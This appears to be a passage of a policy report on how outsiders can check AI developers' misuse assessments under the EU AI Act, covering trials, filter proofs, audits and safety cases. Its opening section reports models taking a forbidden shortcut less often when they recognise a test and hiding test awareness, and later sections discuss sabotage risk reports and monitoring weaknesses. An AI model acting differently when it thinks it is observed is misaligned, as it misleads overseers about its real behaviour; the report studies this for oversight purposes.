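The newest models give more reason for concern because they may behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by taking a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only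 from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task and an unusually obvious hint. But if real use resembles the version without the hint, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would have understated how often it takes the shortcut by a factor of almost five.

Anthropic looks for this effect in its own audits. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it examined the model's internal activity and linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A checker needs to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a failure rate. The direction isn't obvious, because a model might also behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions have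 no consequences.

It isn't reassuring either when a model's answers don't mention being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could tell tests from real conversations by looking at the internal activity of six open models, but at least 93.9% of the models' answers did not mention a test. They also cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output mentioned being tested so often.

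The CV company can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by making them look like real work. Old applications with an instruction added are less obviously a test than 520 CVs from "Test Applicant 1" to "Test Applicant 520". The company can also run both batches and compare the results. None of this matters for the recruiter who wants to choose whom to dismiss, because that misuse does not depend on how the model behaves.

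### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A count of harmful answers doesn't show whether anyone could do harm with them. To find out, researchers can compare people who are given an AI system with people who aren't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison among 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

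Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting people's chances of completing the tasks by about three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

The team had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Four successes out of 77 put the upper limit at about 13%, which rules out a rate near 40% for similar novices with the same models and conditions. But the trial doesn't rule out that AI doubles a low rate. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

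Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These comparisons aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

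The trial can't replace an assessment of a current model. It used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. The participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, so the result doesn't apply to trained biologists. They also had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, whereas a real attacker would have to find the materials and combine the steps. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

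Like the biology trial, the CV company's trial of summaries with and without dates could include too few people to detect a real difference. If managers infer illness about equally often from both versions, the company should therefore report the confidence interval along with that result.

### Mathematical guarantees for filters

A proof can cover every input of a certain kind, including inputs no tester has tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for such proofs for safety filters, which are models that score a text for harm and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. They trained three filters to recognise toxic language, using the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

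Each filter turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its last step computes a score from a weighted sum of them. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each filter and recorded the range of each number. Together the ranges form a box with thousands of texts inside it. They then found the lowest score in the box by setting each number to whichever end of its range lowers the score. If the filter would still block a text with that score, it blocks everything in the box, so one calculation covers infinitely many cases.

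Every box failed, even when the team replaced one large box with several small ones. A box can't pass if it contains a text that the filter misses, and the filters had already missed some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes, scoring them between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. The worst corner of a box may be a combination of numbers that no real text produces, and the method can't turn it back into words.

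A second method replaced the box with a cloud, dense where toxic texts are common and thin where they are rare, and calculated how much of the cloud the filter would block: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's result to 100%, but at that threshold BERT also blocked 59 of 100 harmless texts in a separate test, so few companies would want to use it. Llama's 80% may be partly due to a poorly fitting cloud, since Llama classified 98.5% of the test texts correctly and was too large for the more accurate version of the method.

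The guarantees also cover only the last step of the filter. They do not show that every toxic text ends up in the box or the cloud, so an attacker might find wording that the earlier steps place somewhere else. They also do not cover kinds of harm that are missing from the examples, so a filter with a perfect certificate for toxic language might still let through a request for help with a weapon.

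It is easier to prove that an ordinary software rule works than that a learned filter does. If the CV screener accepts a file only when it has an application number from the vacancy's own form, a checker can confirm this by reading the code instead of trying 520 times to upload the CVs of current staff. But this proves only that the rule works. The recruiter could still misuse the screener by advertising her colleagues' jobs and telling them all to apply.

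## Who checks the assessment, and on what evidence?

The AI Act does not require anyone outside the CV company to read its misuse assessment before the screener goes on sale. It does require a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements, but providers of hiring systems do this themselves. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models, however, report to a regulator and usually have to bring in outside evaluators.

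### Internal control and notified bodies

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, distinguish two routes to conformity. Under internal control, the provider compares its own quality management and technical documentation with the Act's requirements. Under the other route, the comparison is made by a notified body, an independent testing and certification organisation that national authorities have approved for the task.

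Under Article 43, hiring software, credit scoring, exam scoring and nearly everything else on the Act's list of high-risk uses go through internal control. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need an outside assessor unless their providers have fully applied harmonised standards and choose internal control. Products that already need an outside assessor under other safety law, such as medical devices, keep that assessor, who also checks the AI requirements. The European Commission can later move hiring systems to outside assessment.

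So one of the CV company's own employees reviews the file, and the company signs a declaration that the screener complies. It adds the CE mark, enters the screener in an EU database and keeps the documentation for ten years. A national regulator can ask for it at any time but might not do so until something has gone wrong, so the first outsider to read the list of misuses could be somebody investigating the dismissals.

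A notified body would read the same list before sale. It can demand more evidence, run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing, and refuse a certificate. It also has no stake in the launch date, although the provider pays its fee. But its assessors might know a lot about quality management and nothing about how managers read CVs. They would miss the manager who reads a gap in a CV as a sign of illness, just as the company did.

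### The risk management file and the draft standard

On both routes, the risk management file is the main evidence about misuse, and the draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, offers a way to read it. The standard's clause on foreseeable misuse comes directly after the one on intended purpose. The next two clauses cover the system's risk-related characteristics and the hazards and scenarios that follow from them. Later clauses cover risk estimation, testing, safeguards and residual risk.

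A checker can follow one misuse through these stages. For the dismissals, the file should contain a scenario in which staff lose their jobs, an estimate of how often that might happen, a test of the upload restriction and an estimate of the remaining risk. If the test is missing, she can identify that as a fault without forming an opinion about AI.

The title of one clause, "Completeness of risk control", could mislead her. In the medical-device standard ISO 14971, the clause of that name requires the manufacturer to confirm that it has dealt with every hazardous situation it identified. If the European clause works the same way, the CV company can satisfy it even if the manager is missing from its list.

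*AI Risk Management* is still a draft. Once CEN and CENELEC finish it, the Commission can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers would not have to use the standard, but regulators would then have to presume that any system complying with it met the legal requirements it covers, until somebody showed otherwise. An annex to the draft matches its clauses to those requirements.

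For foreseeable misuse, this presumption could help either the regulator or the provider. To claim it, a provider would have to show that it followed the draft's clause on misuse, and therefore that it searched for misuses, which is only implicit in Article 9. But a provider with an orderly procedure and a poor list of misuses would be presumed to comply. The regulator would have to prove the shortcoming, most easily by naming a foreseeable misuse that the procedure should have found.

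### Eight controls and one test

Buscemi and colleagues translated the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 66 checks under eleven headings. Only 13 of the checks are tests, which measure how a system behaves. The rest are controls, which examine processes such as governance and documentation.

Eight of the nine checks under risk management are controls, such as confirming that the provider has described the system and its purpose, identified risks in a structured way, ranked them and planned how to monitor the product after sale. The ninth is a test that looks for anomalies and new hazards while people are using the system, which is too late for a check before release. Red-teaming is covered under technical robustness, where the checker examines whether the provider did any adversarial testing.

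The CV company would do well on these checks because it identified risks in a structured way, wrote down forty misuse types and ranked them. The eight controls are good evidence that an assessment took place but, like any check of procedure, they give only indirect evidence of whether the list of misuse types is adequate.

More software tests would not solve this, because the summary that the manager misreads is correct. The checker needs to compare the company's list with one written independently, which none of the nine checks requires. The closest check in the mapping, under fairness, covers whether affected users and communities took part in design and testing. An applicant who had lost two years to illness might well have foreseen the manager's misreading. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their mapping as exhaustive, so an auditor could add a second list to the risk-management checks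 without departing from it.

### The AI Office's powers

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk answer to the AI Office, which receives their Model Reports around the time of release. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has also been able to enforce the rules. The Act allows the Commission, acting through the Office, to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require a provider to withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving false or incomplete answers.

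The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU, writes that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then and that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

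The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower channel could matter most for misuse assessments. If a manager has removed an awkward entry from the list of misuses, the final report won't show the removal, and an employee who was present may be the only person able to tell the Office.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. With a dated Model Report, the Office can also check whether a company had listed the danger before the incident.

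Comparing one company's report with another's is harder. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, found in its October 2026 paper *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. Suppose one provider reports that novices with its model complete 1.4 times as many laboratory tasks as novices with only the internet, and another reports that its model beats most virologists in a written exam. Both results may be sound, but the Office can't tell from them which model would be more useful to an attacker. Even two laboratory trials would be hard to compare if the control group had the internet in one and last year's model in the other.

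GovAI found two further obstacles. Evaluations have mostly covered the standard public product and have less consistently covered trusted access programmes, which may give vetted customers, such as biologists, a version with fewer restrictions. The Office learns little about how providers monitor and respond to new findings before and after release. The report recommends a standard format for stating how much a model improves people's performance, and a named response for each threshold of dangerous capability. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code.

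A common format would help the Office judge whether assessments are adequate, as well as compare risk levels. If three providers list a certain route to a biological weapon and a fourth does not, the Office can ask the fourth about the omission. Such omissions are hard to see while each provider divides up the subject in its own way.

### Who counts as an independent evaluator

Under the Code of Practice, signatories must have independent outside evaluators test a model as well as their own staff. A signatory is exempt if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exemption depends on what "qualified" means, which the AI Office is still defining. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for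 qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the subject, know how to run evaluations, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. Those criteria are hard to settle when evaluators get most of their work from a small group of developers.

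The Office has planned a workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get the same kind of access as employees to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether this access should include training data and incident records, on what grounds a provider could redact a report, and whether the report should state that a redaction affects its conclusions. It also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and cooling-off periods.

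Embedded access would be a better way to check a list of misuses than reading the finished file. An evaluator inside the CV company could attend the meeting where someone suggests that managers will draw conclusions from gaps and a colleague replies that no manager would do that. The file might not record either remark.

Providers also do some of the checking themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rule that signatories must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An outside checker can ask who was responsible for providing assurance on the misuse list, and whether that person could have delayed the launch.

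### Can regulators rely on self-declaration?

In November 2026 the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that campaign on AI safety, sent EU leaders an open letter. As Uuk summarises it, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as how much computing power they used and how their models performed in evaluations.

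*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring a regulator's approval before the most capable AI models are released, recounts the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide. In 1937 an American manufacturer's laboratory cleared this liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The company could truthfully have declared that it had tested the product before sale, but its tests were inadequate. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to a regulator before selling a drug.

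There are good arguments for self-declaration too. The provider knows the product best, and a regulator that had to approve every CV screener and exam marker would need a large staff or would build up a long queue. A written declaration also gives the regulator something to enforce. If the CV company declares that it tested the upload restriction and an investigator later finds that it did not, the company is responsible for a false statement as well as a poor product.

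Providers sometimes disclose problems that outsiders would probably not have found. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one example. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The disclosure reflects well on the company's reporting, but the gap took eleven months to fix, which suggests that its internal checks were weak.

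Outside approval would not by itself produce a complete list either. *Certified Safe* takes American aircraft certification as its model and cites that system's excellent record, but it says that specifying a comprehensive list of requirements for safe release is a major challenge for AI. A regulator writing that list could overlook the same misuses as the provider.

On balance, self-declaration is reasonable evidence that an assessment took place, because penalties deter lying and an investigator can examine the records later. It is much weaker evidence that the list was adequate. If nobody at the CV company thought of the manager, the company would honestly declare an incomplete list adequate, and a penalty for lying does not prevent that mistake.

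### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Few outside reviews of a developer's own risk assessment have been published. Several are by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and concern Anthropic. In October 2025 Anthropic released Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) with an internal review and one by METR. The report dealt with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, rather than with misuse by people. But in both cases a reviewer has the same difficult task of judging whether the developer looked for the right dangers and looked hard enough.

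The next report, from February 2026, argued that a model automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. That conclusion is about the report's argument, so the risk could still be very low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reviewer who reached the same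 conclusion about the CV screener would tell the company that its product is probably safe enough to sell, but that the company's assessment is not her reason for thinking so.

METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. But that version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and they led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

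Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that the publication process did not change their conclusions, which is reassuring about this review. But if companies can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the rest, and readers cannot count the reviews that were never published.

A second review of the August report had better terms. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted information. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning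 threshold. The two reviews of the August report cover different subjects, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access contributed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed to giving embedded evaluators such as METR lasting access, which he compared to the way some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

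In its published criticism, METR twice told Anthropic that its arguments were inadequate, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company to be critical. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could stop inviting METR after an unwelcome finding, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away. The AI Office has the legal authority that METR lacks, so it would make sense for embedded evaluators to report to the Office as well as to the company.

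METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also questions the timing of these checks, arguing that, for misalignment, assessing a company periodically looks much more promising than assessing one model when it goes public. Developers use their models internally before releasing them, as the Hugging Face attack showed, so a check tied to public release can come after the harm. For the CV screener, checking at release still makes sense, because the recruiter can't misuse the product before then.

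### Compulsory audits of platforms and hiring software

Under one EU law, outsiders already check a company's own assessment of foreseeable harm. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess each year the risks their services pose to society, including foreseeable negative effects. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the platforms must also undergo audits of their compliance. Each platform pays an independent auditor, whose opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. The first audit reports came out in late 2024.

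Unlike internal control, this gives the public a named auditor and a yearly document, although platforms may remove confidential information before publication. But the auditor judges whether the platform met its legal duties, and can do so by examining how the platform identified its risks, without writing an independent list. A positive opinion is therefore better evidence that the platform carried out an assessment than that it identified the right risks. There is little evidence on how often these auditors notice an omitted risk.

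New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software much like the CV screener, has left a clearer record. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to help decide on hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the result, and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

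| | Employers | Audit reports found | Notices to applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The data can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers without a report broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. Whether it does depends partly on how they use the software. An employer that ranks applicants by the screener's score alone needs an audit, but one that gives the score no more weight than an interview does not. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer without a report may also use no such tool, or may have hidden the report deep in its website. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty about what a missing report means.

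The reports that employers published compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. American employers conventionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were below it. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

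Employers have a reason not to publish a bad result. The law itself does not prohibit or penalize a biased tool, but an applicant could use the result as evidence in a discrimination suit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 a year, which may be less than such a suit would cost. A provider that had to publish its complete list of misuses would be similarly tempted to leave out the worst ones, which is a reason to give the full list to a regulator in confidence and the public a summary.

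A regulator helps only if it is good at finding problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the agency had found one case of non-compliance at 32 companies, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and complaint handling. *Null Compliance* had already pointed out that enforcement relies on complaints, though applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them.

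The audits are narrow. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, and note that even some auditors who do this work say it is not a full evaluation of a hiring tool. The city's rules specify which ratios to report, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that they leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit of the CV screener could follow every rule without mentioning the dismissals or the manager.

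### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long asked for them. A risk management file contains much of the same evidence, but a safety case also has to state what each piece of evidence is meant to prove. For the CV screener, the argument might rest on four claims:

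| Claim | Evidence | How a checker could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The list includes the foreseeable misuses that matter | Two lists written separately; interviews with recruiters and rejected applicants | Write her own list for one function and compare |
| Each listed misuse has a safeguard, or a reason for having none | The completed grid | Look for reasons that nobody could test |
| The safeguards work in the version on sale | Test reports; the code for the upload rule | Repeat some of the tests on a purchased copy |
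| The remaining risk is acceptable | Estimates of frequency and severity; a criterion fixed in advance | Double the least certain estimate and see whether the conclusion survives |

The first row is the most useful addition because it requires the company to state that its list of misuses is adequate and to give reasons. In an ordinary file, the company assumes this without saying so. Once the reasons are written down, a checker can reject them without having to find a missing misuse herself. If the only evidence is that four engineers met for an afternoon, the claim fails even if she can't think of anything they overlooked.

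Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, has this form. The seventh of the eight numbered claims in its section on misalignment is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered the right ways harm could come about. The report also lists limitations, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* describes the company's 2025 pilot as the first time a model developer made something like a safety case.

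Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders have much to verify yet. She argues that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Anthropic's numbered claims partly address the first problem, but several are claims that something is "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", and it is hard to say what observation would prove these wrong. The CV company has an easier task, because a claim such as "the screener accepts only CVs from the vacancy's own form" is either true or false.

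A safety case can also make a poor assessment look rigorous. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had completed its safety case only about a year earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. It also found that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief. To make this less likely, a regulator could ask the CV company to write down, before its analysis begins, what finding would make it postpone the launch.

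## Can a duty to assess unknown misuse be verified?

A checker can prove that the CV company's list of misuses is incomplete by naming one foreseeable misuse that is not on it. To prove that the list is complete, she would have to show that every foreseeable misuse is on it. If F is the set of foreseeable misuses and L is the company's list, then

L is incomplete if at least one member of F is missing from L

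L is complete if every member of F is in L

She can't go through all of F, because the only lists of F that exist are of the kind she is trying to check.

This problem arises even if F is finite. The screener may have only sixty foreseeable misuses, but they depend on what recruiters, managers and applicants would think of doing, and no rule lists them all and shows when the list is complete. Where such a rule exists, a finite check can prove completeness. For example, the checker can confirm that the company answered all 64 cells of its grid, because the company fixed the cells in advance.

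Nobody can verify before release that an assessment covered every foreseeable misuse. Regulators can replace the duty to cover them all with narrower duties that a checker can verify, but each of these omits part of the original duty.

### Missed and unforeseeable misuse

The duty covers only misuse that the company could reasonably have foreseen. Suppose that two misuses are missing from the list on release day. One is the manager who takes a gap in a CV for illness. The other begins a year later, when landlords start telling would-be tenants to request their scores from employers they once applied to, and to hand them over as proof of reliability. (EU data protection law lets people ask for the data that an organisation holds about them.)

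The company should have foreseen the manager's misuse. It is harder to say whether it should have foreseen the landlords'. Most engineers would never have thought of it, but a privacy lawyer might have, because making people request their own records is a long-standing tactic. British law already makes it an offence to demand police or health records obtained this way.

On release day, the checker can see only that neither is in the file. She can't give an example of a misuse nobody could have foreseen, because naming one shows that somebody could foresee it. If she finds nothing missing, the list may be complete, it may lack only unforeseeable misuses, or she may have overlooked the same foreseeable ones as the company. The company has fallen short only in the last case, but she has the same evidence in all three.

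An incident after release provides a concrete example of misuse that wasn't available before. Reviewers can then debate whether it was foreseeable, though hindsight may bias them. A regulator can therefore require a dated list of foreseeable misuses before release and score it against later incidents. If the company doesn't want to publish the list, it can register a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It should register only one hash. Otherwise, it could write ten lists and later reveal whichever best matched the incidents.

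The score comes only after the product is on sale, too late to help the people harmed in the incidents. It gives a buyer of the company's next screener some evidence of how carefully the company works, but it can't show that the new list is good.

### An open set of uses

A HAZOP team can finish its work because a chemical plant has a fixed number of pipes, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to check. Even a system with one small job can be hard to assess if it acts by itself and anyone can talk to it. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. Months later, with better models and a second agent as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's offices, but that result was a poor guide to what would happen with other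 users. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly treats a system as having clear boundaries when it goes into use and fairly stable risks afterwards. Both assumptions fit agents poorly. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, so Article 9 might not apply to an agent that runs a shop.

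Since nobody can check the list against all possible uses, a regulator could specify the search instead. It could require the CV company to hire three people who have run hiring departments, two security testers and an employment lawyer, and to give each of them forty hours. Their last 200 findings would have to include no new type of misuse. A checker can confirm all this from contracts, timesheets and the log. If the findings are independent, the checker can also be 95% confident that less than about 1.5% of the same team's further findings would be of a new type.

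A company can meet the stopping rule by luck if it may keep testing until it passes. Suppose the rule requires 200 findings in a row without a new type. Even if 1.5% of findings were still of a new type, the company would get such a run after about 1,300 findings on average. It should therefore say in advance when the final run begins, and report every run that fails.

Meeting this duty doesn't show whether different assessors would have found more potential misuse. An employment lawyer might never think of misuse by landlords, however many hours the company pays for.

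### How ISO 21448 handles unknown hazards

The car industry has a standard for hazards that nobody has listed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers driving functions that can cause harm although nothing has broken. A camera may fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun, or a driver may stop watching the road because the car seems to be managing. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups:

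| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm that the function behaves safely | Redesign or restrict the function until the risk is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | No action needed, though tests may reveal some | Search for them, and show that those left are rare enough |

Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and long drives on public roads. When they find one, they treat it like any other known scenario. The manufacturer decides how rare harm has to be and how much testing would show it. For example, if it wants at most one hazardous event per million kilometres, the rule of three gives a target of about three million kilometres without a hazardous event. After the cars are on sale, the manufacturer keeps watching for scenarios it missed.

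The manufacturer can therefore estimate how often unknown scenarios still cause problems without having to list them. This works because a test car on ordinary roads meets roughly the same conditions as customers' cars will.

The CV company could copy this with a supervised trial at real employers. If no unlisted harmful use appeared in 3,000 vacancies, the company could be 95% confident that such uses occur in fewer than about one vacancy in 1,000. But that assumes it would notice them and that recruiters behave normally while they know they are being watched, when few would use the system to pick colleagues for dismissal.

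ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats and what it calls feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate a function's intended use. It would cover the inattentive driver but not someone who tricks the car into detecting hands on the wheel. The exclusion makes sense for a method that relies on sampling, because attackers adapt to defenses in a way that conditions such as the sun's angle do not. For example, an applicant who learns that the screener removes white text can switch to one-point type. A provider could use the standard's approach for careless misuse but would need another one for attackers.

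### Harm the model can't see

A provider may list a misuse correctly and still be unable to test for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, where a criminal sends an email to lure somebody to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful content is on the web page, which is not shown to the model that writes the email. A model could refuse all requests for phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, which would also stop legitimate marketing.

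They think red-teaming shouldn't be expected to settle whether a model can be misused, because it always can be. They would use it for early warning of new abilities and put most defences where the harm happens, such as in email scanners. They accept a few exceptions, including child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements and argues that some safeguards belong in the model. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither thinks testing the model alone is enough.

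Since 2024, agents have weakened the argument about context. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends the link has every step of the fraud in its context. But a criminal can still split the work between several accounts, and the CV screener still has no information about the manager's disapproval of a two-year gap.

A provider can often learn more by monitoring the product after release. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is easier to judge an account from hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives. Article 72 of the AI Act requires monitoring for high-risk systems. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data from deployers or other sources on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. The monitoring must follow a written plan that is part of the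 technical documentation.

A checker can therefore examine the plan before release. She can ask whether the CV company will count rejected uploads of staff CVs, who will read the figures, and what number would trigger a new assessment. After release, she can compare the records with the plan.

But monitoring detects only misuse that leaves a trace. Suppose each applicant whom a manager wrongly takes to be ill has a 5% chance of finding out and reporting it. On average, the first report would come from the twentieth victim. If the chance is close to zero, which is more realistic here, the company could follow its monitoring plan perfectly for years without learning of the problem.

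### Abilities that arrive after the assessment

People can make a model more capable without retraining it. The Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists access to additional tools and more computing power per answer among the changes that may undermine a provider's case for release. A provider that deliberately makes such a change must complete a new assessment before offering the changed model. The provider has less control over customers who build their own tools around the model.

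Capability thresholds deal with part of this problem. For example, a provider can measure how well its model hacks and decide in advance which safeguards each level of skill requires, without having to predict every crime the model might assist. The Code calls these levels systemic risk tiers. They must be measurable, and for each risk the provider must define at least one tier that its model has not yet reached.

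METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a tier. A model reaches the hacking tier if it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to verify the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and use training and filters to block harmful answers. One measurement therefore triggers safeguards against blackmail, espionage and crimes that nobody at the company has thought of.

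A checker can repeat the measurement, but the result doesn't show that eight hours is the right threshold or that the safeguards are strong enough. METR warns that the safeguards in its example may not be sufficient. The test could also understate the model's abilities if the model lacked tools that criminals later build.

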